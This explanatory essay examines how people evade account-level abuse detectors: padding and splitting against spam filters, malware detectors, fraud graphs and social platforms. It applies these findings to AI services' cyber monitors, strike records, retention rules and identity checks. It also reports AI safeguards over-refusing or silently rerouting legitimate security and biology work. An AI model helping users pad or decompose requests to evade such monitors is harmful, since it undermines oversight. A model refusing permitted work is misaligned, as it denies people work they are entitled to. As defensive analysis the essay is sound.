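In a spam filter that adds up a score for each word, words more common in legitimate mail than in spam have negative scores and lower the total. Spammers noticed this and began adding such words to their messages, a tactic known as a good-word attack.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many words spammers would need to add to a message to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy training sets the weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate messages, a high rate that partly reflects labelling mistakes.

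| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely |
| By comparing public texts with spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| By testing the filter, taking any words that help | 59 words (3,083 test messages) | 20 words (4,262 test messages) |
| By testing the filter, taking the strongest words | 29 words (61,982 test messages) | 9 words (68,987 test messages) |

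Random words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Padding helps only if it resembles what the filter has learned to trust.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was gaming it, but it was much easier to fool once a spammer could test it. It gave a few words very large weights, and those words were the most useful for a spammer to find. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words to fool it.

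Retraining was the only defence they found effective. With the strongest words, padding got 87% of previously blocked spam past naive Bayes and nearly all of it past the other filter. After retraining on padded spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the padding. However, the padding in the test came from the same word lists as the padding in the training data, so the result doesn't show how long a filter would stay ahead of spammers who keep looking for new words.

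Retraining can also hurt innocent senders, because the filter may start treating the ordinary words that spammers add as padding as signs of spam in anyone's mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which padded spam made a filter more likely to classify messages as spam and raised its false-positive rate. An account-level detector could likewise start to flag harmless subjects that misusers use as padding.

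Spam filters score senders as well as words, so spammers split a campaign across many internet addresses and domains, with each sending too little to get a bad reputation. A million messages sent from 2,000 addresses is only 500 per address. This is called snowshoe spam, because a snowshoe spreads a person's weight over the snow. Defenders responded by judging larger units, such as a whole block of neighbouring addresses, or by checking the website the messages advertise. Blocking a range of addresses also blocks any honest senders in it. The advertised website is a better clue because the spammer's customers must be able to reach the seller.

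### Harmless content in malicious files

In 2019, security researchers found that they could get most malicious files past a commercial antivirus product by appending harmless text to them. Herzog and colleagues cite a test of another detector in which added content cut its scores for malicious PDFs from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Another team got phishing pages past the classifier in Google's Chrome browser by adding content to them.

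Incer and colleagues had published a defence, the monotone detector mentioned earlier, in the 2018 paper *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. It lost about 13% in detection rate, which they considered the trade-off for security.

The loss in performance was larger when Herzog and colleagues tested monotone detectors on Android apps. They used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, trained each detector on the first year and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. Simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. The boosted trees in the second row follow Incer's design.

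| Type of detector | Ordinary version, no padding | Ordinary version, all malware padded | Monotone version, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Simple neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues' design | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

No attack got a detected app past any monotone version. But when attackers padded every malicious app, the monotone neural network still did worse than the ordinary one. In the last row, the ordinary version was only 1.7 points worse than the monotone one under attack, and 9.7 points better when there was no attack. Monthly updates made this possible by adding padded apps to the training data. Before that, the strongest attack had got 96.5% of detected malware past the same ordinary detector.

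For this design, a monotone rule is worth using only if most attackers pad or if the defender can't count on seeing padded examples. The second condition is quite likely. Analysts labeled the apps whose classifications were least certain, so an attacker could avoid review by padding until the detector misclassified the app with high confidence. When the simulated attackers did this, the ordinary version's score fell to 30.3, eight points below the monotone version's.

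### Fake ratings and followers

People who sell fake ratings and followers need many accounts to link to the same few customers. To make each account look normal, they also have it rate legitimate products or follow celebrities, a tactic called camouflage. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage*, a 2018 paper, found that a moderate amount of camouflage was enough to defeat some earlier detection scores.

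Hooi and colleagues designed FRAUDAR in 2016 to resist camouflage. It doesn't ask what share of an account's links are suspicious. It looks for a group of accounts and targets with unusually many links among them, using the density

*g*(*S*) = *f*(*S*) / |*S*|,

where *S* is the group, |*S*| is the number of accounts and targets in it, and *f*(*S*) is the total suspiciousness of its members and of the links between them. *No Place to Hide* (2018), which describes another fraud detector, uses a measure of the same form.

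Suppose 50 fake accounts each rate the same 20 products. If every link counts as 1 and the members have no suspiciousness of their own, the group has 1,000 links and 70 members, a density of 14.3 links per member. Now each account also rates 80 honest products. Only 20% of its ratings are now fake, so a detector based on that share would score it as much less suspicious. But the group's density is still 14.3, because the new links lead out of the group and change neither its total suspiciousness, *f*(*S*), nor its size, |*S*|.

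Careless camouflage can make the accounts easier to find. If all 50 accounts picked the same 80 honest products, the larger group would have 5,000 links among 150 members, a density of 33.3. The honest products would also come under suspicion.

Popular targets could also form dense groups just because everyone links to them. FRAUDAR therefore gives a link less weight the more links its target has, using 1/log(*d* + 5) for a target with *d* links. The discount depends on the target's links because, if it depended on the account's, a fake account could make its fake links count for less by adding honest ones. Fraudsters can still lower the weights somewhat by tricking real users into linking to their targets. But the logarithm changes slowly, so when a target goes from 100 links to 1,000, the weight of each link falls by only about a third.

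There are too many possible groups to check them all. FRAUDAR starts with every account and target, repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the remaining group densest, and keeps the densest group it finds along the way. That group is always at least half as dense as the densest group that exists. For example, if its density is 3, no group has a density above 6.

Hiding therefore takes more accounts. If every link still counts as 1, a seller who needs 1,000 fake ratings for 20 products must use at least 147 accounts instead of 50 to keep the density at 6 or less. The guarantee doesn't show that a dense group is fraudulent, and it doesn't protect against fraud sparser than the bound.

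Fraudsters exploit that gap by splitting their work across many accounts. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* mentions a campaign on the Chinese platform Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed only 20 customers. Each account contributes at most 20 links, so the density can't exceed 20. FRAUDAR's discount for popular targets lowers that limit to about 1.3, while the 50 accounts in the example have a density of about 3.6 after the same discount. The paper also found that FRAUDAR performs worse when fraudsters spread their links thinly. So FRAUDAR handles padding well, but a seller with enough cheap accounts can still evade it.

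Companies still find this approach useful. *Dupin* (2025) describes a system developed with Grab, a delivery and payments company in Southeast Asia. The system looks for dense groups of transactions to catch people who abuse coupons and rebates, and is meant to search networks with billions of links within seconds.

### What carries over to accounts judged on text

AI services can copy the bank rule of adding up each person's activity, but they have less information to work with. A bank can add two $6,000 deposits to get $12,000 without knowing what the money is for. An AI service can't determine by adding scores whether two harmless-looking questions are halves of a dangerous plan or of a school project. Banks also check their customers' identities, while many AI accounts require little more than a phone number.

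The structuring cases are a strong argument against treating padding or splitting as an offence in itself. Even though prosecutors had to prove knowledge and intent, the seizures fell mostly on people who had earned their money legally. Having two AI accounts or a mixed history has more innocent explanations than depositing $9,900 five days in a row. A service can use these patterns to choose accounts for review, much as banks file suspicious activity reports, and base any penalty on the misuse itself.

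Retraining will probably work less well for AI services than it did for spam filters. Hotmail users received the spam and could label it, but the only person who sees a harmful answer from an AI model is usually the one who asked for it, and that person won't report it. A service may therefore learn about successful padding late or never. This strengthens the case for a monotone rule, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

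But a monotone rule also protects less when the evidence is text. Herzog and colleagues' guarantee covers only attackers who add things. That limit matters less for malware, because a malicious file has to keep the code that does the damage. A user of an AI service, however, can reword a request or break it into parts, which lowers the message scores before any aggregation rule combines them.

FRAUDAR's central idea, measuring something that padding doesn't change, applies to text. Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor already does something similar by grouping related requests regardless of who sent them. Text is more difficult because two parts of a harmful task don't have to resemble each other, whereas a fake follower has to link to the customer who paid.

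## How have account penalties held up on social platforms?

Penalties based on a single account's record have held up poorly on social platforms. Influence operations and spammers have hidden their activity among ordinary posts for years, and some users come back within days of a ban. Detectors that compare accounts have done better, but researchers can mostly study only offenders who were eventually caught.

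### Strikes that expire

Many platforms give an account a strike each time they remove something it posted. Penalties grow with the number of strikes, from a warning to a temporary block on posting to permanent suspension, and strikes usually expire after a set time. Some platforms also keep a reputation score, which can affect how widely they show an account's posts. If good behaviour raises that score, users can also raise it by padding their history.

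Suppose a platform suspends an account at its third strike within 90 days. Only time removes a strike, so harmless posts can't push it out of the record as they could if the platform looked only at the latest 100 messages. But a patient user can collect two strikes every 90 days, or about eight a year, without being suspended.

A platform also gives strikes only for the violations it catches. If it catches one in five, a user who breaks the rules ten times in 90 days has about a 32% chance of getting at least three strikes. If the user spreads those ten violations evenly over five accounts, no account can get more than two strikes, so none can be suspended.

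### A count and a proportion in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider both the number of violations and their share of the user's activity when deciding whether to suspend a user. Article 23 requires them to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period, and has a similar rule for people who frequently file manifestly unfounded reports or complaints.

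Platforms have to decide case by case. According to Prighter's *Article 23*, an unofficial copy of the text, they must consider at least the number of such items within a given time frame, their share of everything the user submitted, the gravity of the misuse and, where the platform can identify it, the user's intention.

Here is what padding and splitting do to the two numbers when a user posts ten illegal items in a month:

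| How the user posts them | Illegal items per account | Share of each account's posts |
|---|---|---|
| One account, 20 posts | 10 | 50% |
| One account, 1,000 posts | 10 | 1% |
| Five accounts, 20 posts in total | 2 | 50% |
| Five accounts, 1,000 posts in total | 2 | 1% |

Padding lowers only the proportion of misuse on an account, and splitting lowers only the count, so checking both can catch users who rely on just one tactic. Users who both pad and split may still evade detection.

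A platform can limit both the number of an account's violations and their share of its posts. How well this works depends on how the platform combines the two limits, which the article leaves open. If it suspends only accounts that exceed both, a user can escape by padding their history with harmless posts. If exceeding either is enough, the user also has to split violations across accounts, but a busy news outlet could be suspended because its occasional mistakes add up.

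### Everyday posts by influence accounts

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), based in St Petersburg, ran fake accounts that posed as Americans around the 2016 US election. In *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018) sorted 1,133 of its English-language Twitter accounts into five types by what they posted between June 2015 and December 2017. The shares below are calculated from the paper's tweet counts.

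| Account type | Accounts | Share of tweets | Tweets per account | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 36% | 1,100 | Right-wing populism, support for Donald Trump |
| News Feed | 54 | 30% | 10,500 | Links to real local news |
| Left Troll | 230 | 22% | 1,800 | Race and identity, attacks on Hillary Clinton |
| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 12% | 2,000 | Twitter word games |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 0.5% | 80 | An invented food-poisoning scare |

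The news and word-game accounts posted 42% of the tweets, but that isn't the share of non-political posts, because the word-game accounts also made political jokes, some news accounts took a pro-Russian line on world events, and the political accounts also posted about other topics. Linvill and Warren (2020) kept the same five types in a published version covering 2009 to 2018.

Except for some of the Fearmongers, each account kept to its type, so much of the harmless material was on separate accounts and couldn't dilute the political accounts' own records. It could dilute the evidence only if Twitter linked the accounts and then averaged their records. The Russian drone developer's eight ordinary Claude accounts pose the same problem.

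In *THE RUSSIANS ARE HACKING MY BRAIN!*, Linvill, Boatwright and colleagues (2019) sampled individual IRA tweets from the month before the election and classified 52.6% as "camouflage". The next most common types were attacks on the left (12%) and support for the right (7%). Despite the label, tweets alone can't show whether the operators were hiding from Twitter, trying to seem likeable or doing something else.

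### Spambots that looked like people

Some spammers mix harmless posts and spam in the same accounts. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) studied three groups of automated Twitter accounts. One belonged to the campaign of a candidate for mayor of Rome. Its accounts posted a few quotes, songs and YouTube videos a day, but they also all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. Of the other two groups, one advertised a phone app and the other advertised products on Amazon, and both mixed the ads with harmless tweets.

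The researchers checked years later which accounts were still active:

| Type of account | Accounts | Still active | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 3,474 | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| Candidate's retweeters | 994 | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| App promoters | 3,457 | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| Amazon spammers | 467 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Bots posting scam links | 100 | 1% | 99% |
| Fake followers the researchers bought | 3,351 | 25.4% | 73.5% |

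The new spambot accounts survived at about the same rate as real people's accounts. Padding may not be the whole reason, since 89% of an older group of more traditional spambots survived too. Twitter may also have prioritized removing scam links over stopping people from promoting an app.

People did badly at spotting these accounts too. The researchers paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, after checking that they could recognise obvious bots. At least three users judged each account, and the majority answer counted. The users identified 91% of traditional spambots but only 24% of the new ones. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, found few other studies that used crowd workers this way, so the exact figure may not generalise.

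Comparing accounts worked much better. BotOrNot?, a public tool that assessed one account at a time, found only 21% of the candidate's retweeters. Digital DNA, a method that some of the same researchers had developed, found 97%. It turns each account's actions into a string of letters, such as one for a tweet and another for a retweet, and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. An account that looks normal by itself can still share a sequence with hundreds of others.

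The test favoured this method, though, because the researchers had identified the spambots by comparing accounts with each other. BotOrNot? found 95% of the Amazon spammers, and digital DNA found 86%. But only 64% of the accounts BotOrNot? flagged were spammers, while digital DNA flagged no genuine accounts.

### Was the padding meant for people or detectors?

A harmless post can reassure followers and also make misuse a smaller share of an account's record. The candidate's spambots had stolen photos, made-up biographies and thousands of followers, most of them real users, and some people tried to talk to the bots. All of this was useful for reaching voters, whether or not it also helped the bots evade Twitter's detectors.

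*Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media* (Cirone and Hobbs, 2022) describes several possible purposes for the IRA's flooding, including recruitment. In 2015, accounts with no clear political side contacted real users at very high rates, probably to gain followers. In *Russian trolls tried to distract voters with music tweets in 2016* (2022), Cirone gave the example of someone who follows an account for its cat memes and may later get divisive posts from it.

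Another possible purpose is distraction. As the election approached, the fake left-wing accounts posted a lot about entertainment and sports, while the fake right-wing accounts posted almost entirely about politics. Cirone and Hobbs compare this to "flooding", in which authoritarian governments fill social media with trivia to draw attention away from politics. They also suggest the operators may have avoided openly telling people not to vote because Twitter could have noticed and deleted such posts. They say the full strategy is hard to know.

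I think the difference between the left-wing and right-wing accounts is some evidence that the non-political posts weren't mainly meant to fool detectors. The right-wing accounts needed to hide from Twitter just as much, yet by election time they posted little that wasn't political. A study of replies to the IRA accounts, co-written by Linvill, also suggests that the intended audience was human. Users overwhelmingly supported the accounts, especially those that claimed to share their politics, and the accounts got more engagement on days when they received more support.

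When a platform changes its rules, accounts that pad their history to fool detectors should soon change how they pad. Accounts that pad to appeal to followers should do it mostly while they are building an audience. A platform could look for these patterns in its own records, but outside researchers usually don't know when the rules changed.

### Several accounts at once

*An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) studied sockpuppets, or multiple accounts run by the same person, in the comment sections of nine websites, including CNN and Breitbart. The data covered 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts. The researchers counted two accounts as sockpuppets if, in at least three discussions, they posted from the same network address within 15 minutes of each other. After excluding the busiest addresses, which strangers might share, they identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups.

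A single sockpuppet was hard to recognise. A classifier got an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. Sockpuppets swore a little more and wrote slightly shorter sentences than ordinary users, but most differences in their writing were tiny. For example, "I" made up 7.6% of sockpuppets' words and 7.4% of ordinary users'.

Pairs were much easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.91, mostly because of how the two accounts interacted. They appeared together in 6.6 comment threads on average, compared with 0.3 for random pairs of users, and voted on each other's posts 9.4 times, compared with 0.4. Their writing was also similar. Few people seem to have kept one respectable account and one for abuse, which differs from how the IRA divided its work.

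The result partly reflects how the researchers found the sockpuppets, because the data left out anyone who used separate addresses or never posted from two accounts in the same discussion. An AUC of 0.91 also means that, on average, 9% of comparable ordinary accounts would look like a better match than the real partner, or about 90 in a search of 1,000 candidates.

Some of these people ran several accounts openly. Of the 1,350 groups the researchers classified by display name, 403 (30%) used nearly identical names. Their posts got fewer reports and deletions than those of people pretending to be several users.

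### Coming back after a ban

*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) used Wikipedia's records of confirmed sockpuppets to find 8,551 cases in which a banned user opened another account. The median user came back after just under five days. The second account lasted a median of 3.5 days before being banned, compared with 18 days for the first.

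The first ban may have made it harder for people to continue, but the data include only second accounts that Wikipedia also banned. They leave out anyone who came back and either escaped notice or behaved. The researchers cite a Reddit figure that moderators there identify only 10% of ban evaders. If Wikipedia misses a similar share, the typical second account could last much longer than 3.5 days.

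Users who later evaded a ban were less obvious than other banned users even before their first ban. They had made a median of 15 edits over 18 days, compared with three edits over four hours for the others. They also swore less and used fewer offensive usernames.

Users who returned on a second account after a ban often went back to the same subjects. On average, a user's two accounts had 12% of their edited pages in common, compared with 0.01% for unrelated banned accounts. Their vocabulary overlapped by 12%, compared with 5% for the unrelated accounts.

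In 32% of cases, the second account lasted longer than the first. These users swore less than before and chose usernames less like their old ones, but they returned to edit the same pages slightly more than less successful evaders did (14% overlap against 12%).

The researchers trained simple classifiers for four tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict which banned users will come back | AUC 0.78 |
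| Tell a returning user from harmless newcomers after three edits | AUC 0.85 |
| Tell a returning user from other malicious accounts | AUC 0.90 |
| Find the user's earlier account among about 50 candidates | In the top five 99% of the time |

Niverthi and colleagues left usernames out because those are easy to change, much as Hardt and colleagues' rule would suggest. The last result is impressive, but it came from a list of only 50 candidates. The researchers had collected 1.35 million records of banned accounts, and searching them all would turn up far more lookalikes. They say moderators shouldn't punish anyone on suspicion of ban evasion alone.

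Anyone who wants to change a particular Wikipedia page has to edit that page, which leaves a trace. A banned AI user may leave a similar trace by asking about an unfinished project again, though the remaining questions may not resemble the earlier ones.

### Judging an account by what surrounds it

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes DEC, a detector Facebook built that ignores the account's own features. It calculates more than 20,000 features from the people, groups, posts, devices and network addresses connected to an account, and from whatever is connected to those. A user can easily control how many friend requests they send, but not how many their friends send.

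For each type of connection, DEC samples up to 50 neighbours and summarises their features with averages, percentiles and similar statistics. Using several statistics makes padding harder. Suppose a fake account has 50 fake friends whose accounts are all 30 days old. Adding 15 real friends with 1,500-day-old accounts would raise the average account age to about a year. But to raise the 25th percentile above 30 days, the user would need more than 150 real friends. Many people would turn down the requests, and Facebook's other detectors look for large numbers of rejected requests.

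An account's own harmless posts don't directly change its DEC score. The team left out features based on those posts partly because users can manipulate them and partly because they caused mistakes. For example, an experimental spam model relied so heavily on whether someone had posted a link that it flagged almost everyone who had.

Training takes place in two stages, because human labels are expensive:

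1. A neural network learns from about 32 million accounts that user reports and simpler detectors had marked as fake, hacked, spamming or scamming, and 260 million presumed to be harmless. These labels are somewhat unreliable, with 90–95% correct in a check. The network's last hidden layer compresses the 20,000 features into 32 numbers.
2. A set of small decision trees uses those 32 numbers to classify accounts, learning from 240,000 accounts that people had reviewed.

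In a test on accounts that had already got past Facebook's earlier checks, the two-stage system caught 50% of abusive accounts when 95% of its flags were correct. The first stage alone caught 22%. A conventional model that used each account's own behaviour never reached 95% precision.

However, half the accounts in that test were abusive, so 50% recall and 95% precision imply a false-positive rate of about 2.6%. On the live service, where about 5% of accounts would have been abusive without DEC, only about half the flags would be correct at the same cut-off. Facebook presumably used a stricter cut-off, since at least 97% of DEC's live flags were correct during the month it reported.

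Over that month, DEC reduced abusive accounts from an estimated 5.2% of all accounts to 3.8%, a 27% drop. That is a large effect for a system that only examines accounts the other systems missed. But Facebook had more than two billion users, so 3.8% would still be over 75 million abusive accounts.

Xu and colleagues saw no sign of attackers adapting to DEC. Attackers had sometimes adapted to earlier detectors within hours, but Facebook received no reports of this after it deployed DEC. However, the published measurements come from Facebook itself and cover one month of the more than two years DEC had been running.

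Attackers could exploit DEC's limited data on accounts with few connections and its less frequent checks of accounts that have been active longer. They could also have fake accounts befriend each other to control more of the features DEC uses. Xu and colleagues expect this to fail because a group isolated from real users looks suspicious, while connecting to real users brings in data the attacker can't control. FRAUDAR's search for unusually dense groups is another way to catch these accounts.

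An AI service can copy only part of this, because its customers may share devices or payment cards but don't normally have friends or followers there.

### Has generative AI changed evasion?

Generative AI has made fake accounts cheaper to run, but there is less evidence that it has made them harder to catch. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that influence operations using AI now produce content faster and on a larger scale, but that the quality is still low. Its cases include the Russian campaign Doppelgänger and the Chinese campaign Spamouflage.

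Kiowa County Press' *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views* describes an analysis of 1,420 fake Twitter accounts with AI-generated profile pictures and estimates that at least 10,000 such accounts were active every day. It also reports 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write human-sounding posts promoting fake news sites and cryptocurrency scams. It does not compare how long accounts survive with and without AI. The campaigns researchers find are also probably the clumsier ones.

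Judging accounts by their language was difficult even before these tools. *Framing Influence* (Feehan, 2026) shows that the rhetoric most typical of the IRA's tweets overlaps substantially with ordinary American political speech. A platform that removed posts for sounding like the IRA would therefore also remove many posts by real Americans.

I expect AI to weaken some of the signals in these studies more than others. A language model can give each account its own vocabulary and style, which would make the sockpuppets Kumar studied and the returning users Niverthi studied harder to match by their writing. It can also write large numbers of harmless posts, so padding an account's history takes almost no effort. It is much less help in hiding that a group of accounts keeps promoting the same candidate, and it can't make thousands of real people accept a friend request.

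## What do stricter detectors cost users who do nothing wrong?

Stricter detectors harm some innocent users much more than others, because some people's ordinary work looks like misuse, padding or splitting. These users include people who share a login or a network, as well as those with the mixed histories or separate work and home accounts described earlier. If five colleagues share a login, the mistaken flags against all of them add up in one record. A student in a hall of residence shares a network address with hundreds of strangers, one of whom the service may have banned.

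Counting flags magnifies these differences. Suppose a service restricts an account for the rest of the month at its third flag, and a security engineer and a web developer each send 1,000 requests a month. The message-level detector wrongly flags one in 200 of the engineer's requests and one in 20,000 of the developer's. If the mistakes are independent, the service restricts the engineer in 88% of months and the developer in about one month in 50,000. The engineer's error rate per request is 100 times the developer's, but the service restricts the engineer more than 40,000 times as often. The service's overall false-positive rate wouldn't show this difference, because most customers aren't security engineers.

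### OpenAI's coding models in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity capability. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for users of its coding tools, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model. Affected users could get the newer model back by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives people who verify their identity more freedom to do security work.

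The company expected to affect some legitimate users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might ask in order to fix the code and an attacker in order to break in. In the model's safety document, OpenAI reported how its monitor did on a deliberately difficult test set:

| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
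|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

At 24.1% precision, the monitor flags about three acceptable answers for every risky one. Real traffic has more easy cases but also a much smaller share of misuse, so precision there could be higher or lower. OpenAI chose to catch as many risky answers as possible, accepting lower precision, and fed the monitor's results into a record of strikes for each account.

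Complaints began within days. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer reported that the model had suddenly become slower and seemed different. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The switch happened again after the customer had verified their identity. The post doesn't establish whether the cause was a classifier's mistake, a software fault or something in the customer's work. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice, so many users had no easy way to find out that they had been switched to another model.

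Later complaints were about flags that persisted. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports that users filed on GitHub up to August. Ordinary programming words such as "token" and "sync" apparently set off the classifier, and one flag could affect later, unrelated sessions on the same account. Some users also couldn't complete the identity check that was supposed to restore their access. These reports are second-hand and come from people with a reason to complain, so they show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often.

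OpenAI acknowledged early on that Trusted Access wouldn't suit everyone, and planned to "move from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases". It seems to have done this only partly. In June, OpenAI told users that a high volume of risky-looking requests could trigger extra checks on every request from the account, even on unrelated subjects. Activity in Codex, its coding product, could slow the same person's requests in ChatGPT. But users still got the answer from the model they had chosen if it passed the check, a much milder penalty than losing the model.

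By late July, OpenAI had removed the passage about account-level checks from the help page, now titled *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, but that doesn't mean it had stopped using them. GPT-6 Astra refuses more cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and API customers can still lose access to a model entirely.

### Blocking an answer or restricting an account

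A service that judges only single requests loses the protection of the three-flag rule. Suppose a misuser needs ten harmful answers and the detector blocks each attempt with 80% probability. If the service only blocks requests, the misuser can keep trying and will need about 50 attempts. Under the three-flag rule, the misuser gets an average of 3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 answers a month before losing access, so ten answers would take over a year on one account.

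But that rule also restricts the engineer in 88% of months. Blocking single requests would deny the engineer only about five answers in every 1,000.

Neither rule works against decomposition, which OpenAI listed among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex and called under-studied. A service that discards the history can't compensate by blocking more individual requests.

A service can use an account's history without restricting the whole account, though. The checks OpenAI described in June used recent activity to decide which requests needed a second check, but still let harmless answers through. This would have spared the engineer most of the trouble, apart from the delay. It works less well against misuse spread over many harmless-looking answers, because the second check would also have to detect the plan behind them.

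Request-level checks also make mistakes. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that are close to the boundary, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. After the June 2026 release, security researchers complained that even a request for a code review could trigger a block, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. Someone at an AI security startup defended starting strict and relaxing the limits later.

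Anthropic later relaxed its biology checks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of times the system switched to a weaker model after a biology question by about 85%. Those who benefited included people asking about symptoms or lab results, so specialists weren't the only ones the old checks had inconvenienced. The 85% figure doesn't measure whether the new checks catch as much misuse as the old ones.

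### What services keep, and for how long

To judge a long history, a service has to store it, or at least something derived from it. Comparing accounts also means processing the conversations of people nobody suspects.

*How long do you store my data?* gives Anthropic's retention rules for consumers, and the company keeps business customers' flagged conversations for the same length of time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also introduced a 30-day retention rule for businesses that use its most capable models. OpenAI's Zero Data Retention agreements make one exception, for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps because the law requires it to report them.

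| Customer | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers | Gone within 30 days of the user deleting them; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, businesses using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | 30 days, with exemptions for some customers | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| OpenAI, API customers with Zero Data Retention | No storage | No storage, apart from the images above |

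Anthropic may therefore keep a suspicion score for five years after deleting the conversation behind it. Deleting the text protects the user's privacy but also removes the best evidence that the score was wrong. A service could avoid this by deleting the score at the same time, or by ignoring it once nobody can check it.

Zero data retention makes account-level detection harder. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while the safety systems then available for customers with zero retention judged each interaction alone. OpenAI proposed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal without exposing the content. By November, OpenAI required customers with zero retention to set it up before they could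 use GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model.

Customers with zero retention keep their prompts private but lose some features that depend on stored conversations. They may also find it harder to contest a mistake, because OpenAI's staff can't look up the conversation. A yes-or-no warning from Private Safety Processing reveals little, but a detailed category of suspected misuse could reveal what a company is working on.

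Anthropic asks security professionals to make a similar choice. Its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some blocks for approved users, requires data retention by default so that the company can watch for misuse. Customers who use Claude through Google's cloud platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic to take part. Some organisations have exemptions, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control. The history would then be available for safety checks without Anthropic holding it, but small firms and individuals may not qualify.

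### Who can prove they are trustworthy?

Verified access can restore much of what stricter checks take away. Defenders need proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a software flaw is real, to decide which flaws to fix first. In tests published in September, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing these exploits under the standard restrictions, so an unverified professional is blocked from nearly all of this work. With Daybreak Blue, the basic level of OpenAI's renamed Trusted Access programme, the model completed 92%.

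Even approved users don't always get fewer refusals. As of November, Astra still had its standard restrictions under Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI told these users to choose one of two smaller models if they wanted fewer refusals.

The programme is also hard for some people to join. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and a login credential stored on a phone doesn't count. They must also pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI doesn't admit anyone under 18 or offer the programme in every region. Its biology programme admits only organisations, so independent biologists can't join, whatever their qualifications. Anthropic lets individuals apply for the lowest of its three levels of security access but reserves the other two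 for organisations.

Some people, including some refugees and people whose documents have expired, have no valid government ID. Others have good reasons not to show theirs. A researcher who reports security flaws under a pseudonym may fear a lawsuit, and an activist may worry that a government will demand the company's records. A paying customer in the OpenAI forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* objected to having to provide a government ID and a selfie video to use a model that other customers could already use.

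Any company that stores ID scans can leak them. A user can change a leaked password but not a leaked face or date of birth, and the risk lasts as long as the company or its verification vendor keeps the files. The once-in-a-lifetime pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick proposed would reduce this risk where a service only needs to limit each person to one account. It wouldn't be enough for Trusted Access, which also depends on whether the person does legitimate security work.

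Identity checks can wrongly admit dangerous users or exclude honest ones. OpenAI recognised that a failure by its verification vendor could let a dangerous user in. It also had to remove some honest users' access after finding a technical fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

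Users can't contest a restriction they don't know about. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after complaints and made the safeguard visible. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

Telling users that a restriction exists reveals little, because a determined misuser can usually notice that answers have become worse or stopped. Naming the broad reason, such as "suspected malware development", is also fairly safe and lets an innocent user respond with relevant evidence. Listing the exact messages that counted against the account helps an innocent user more, but it also shows a misuser which messages the detector caught and, by omission, which it missed.

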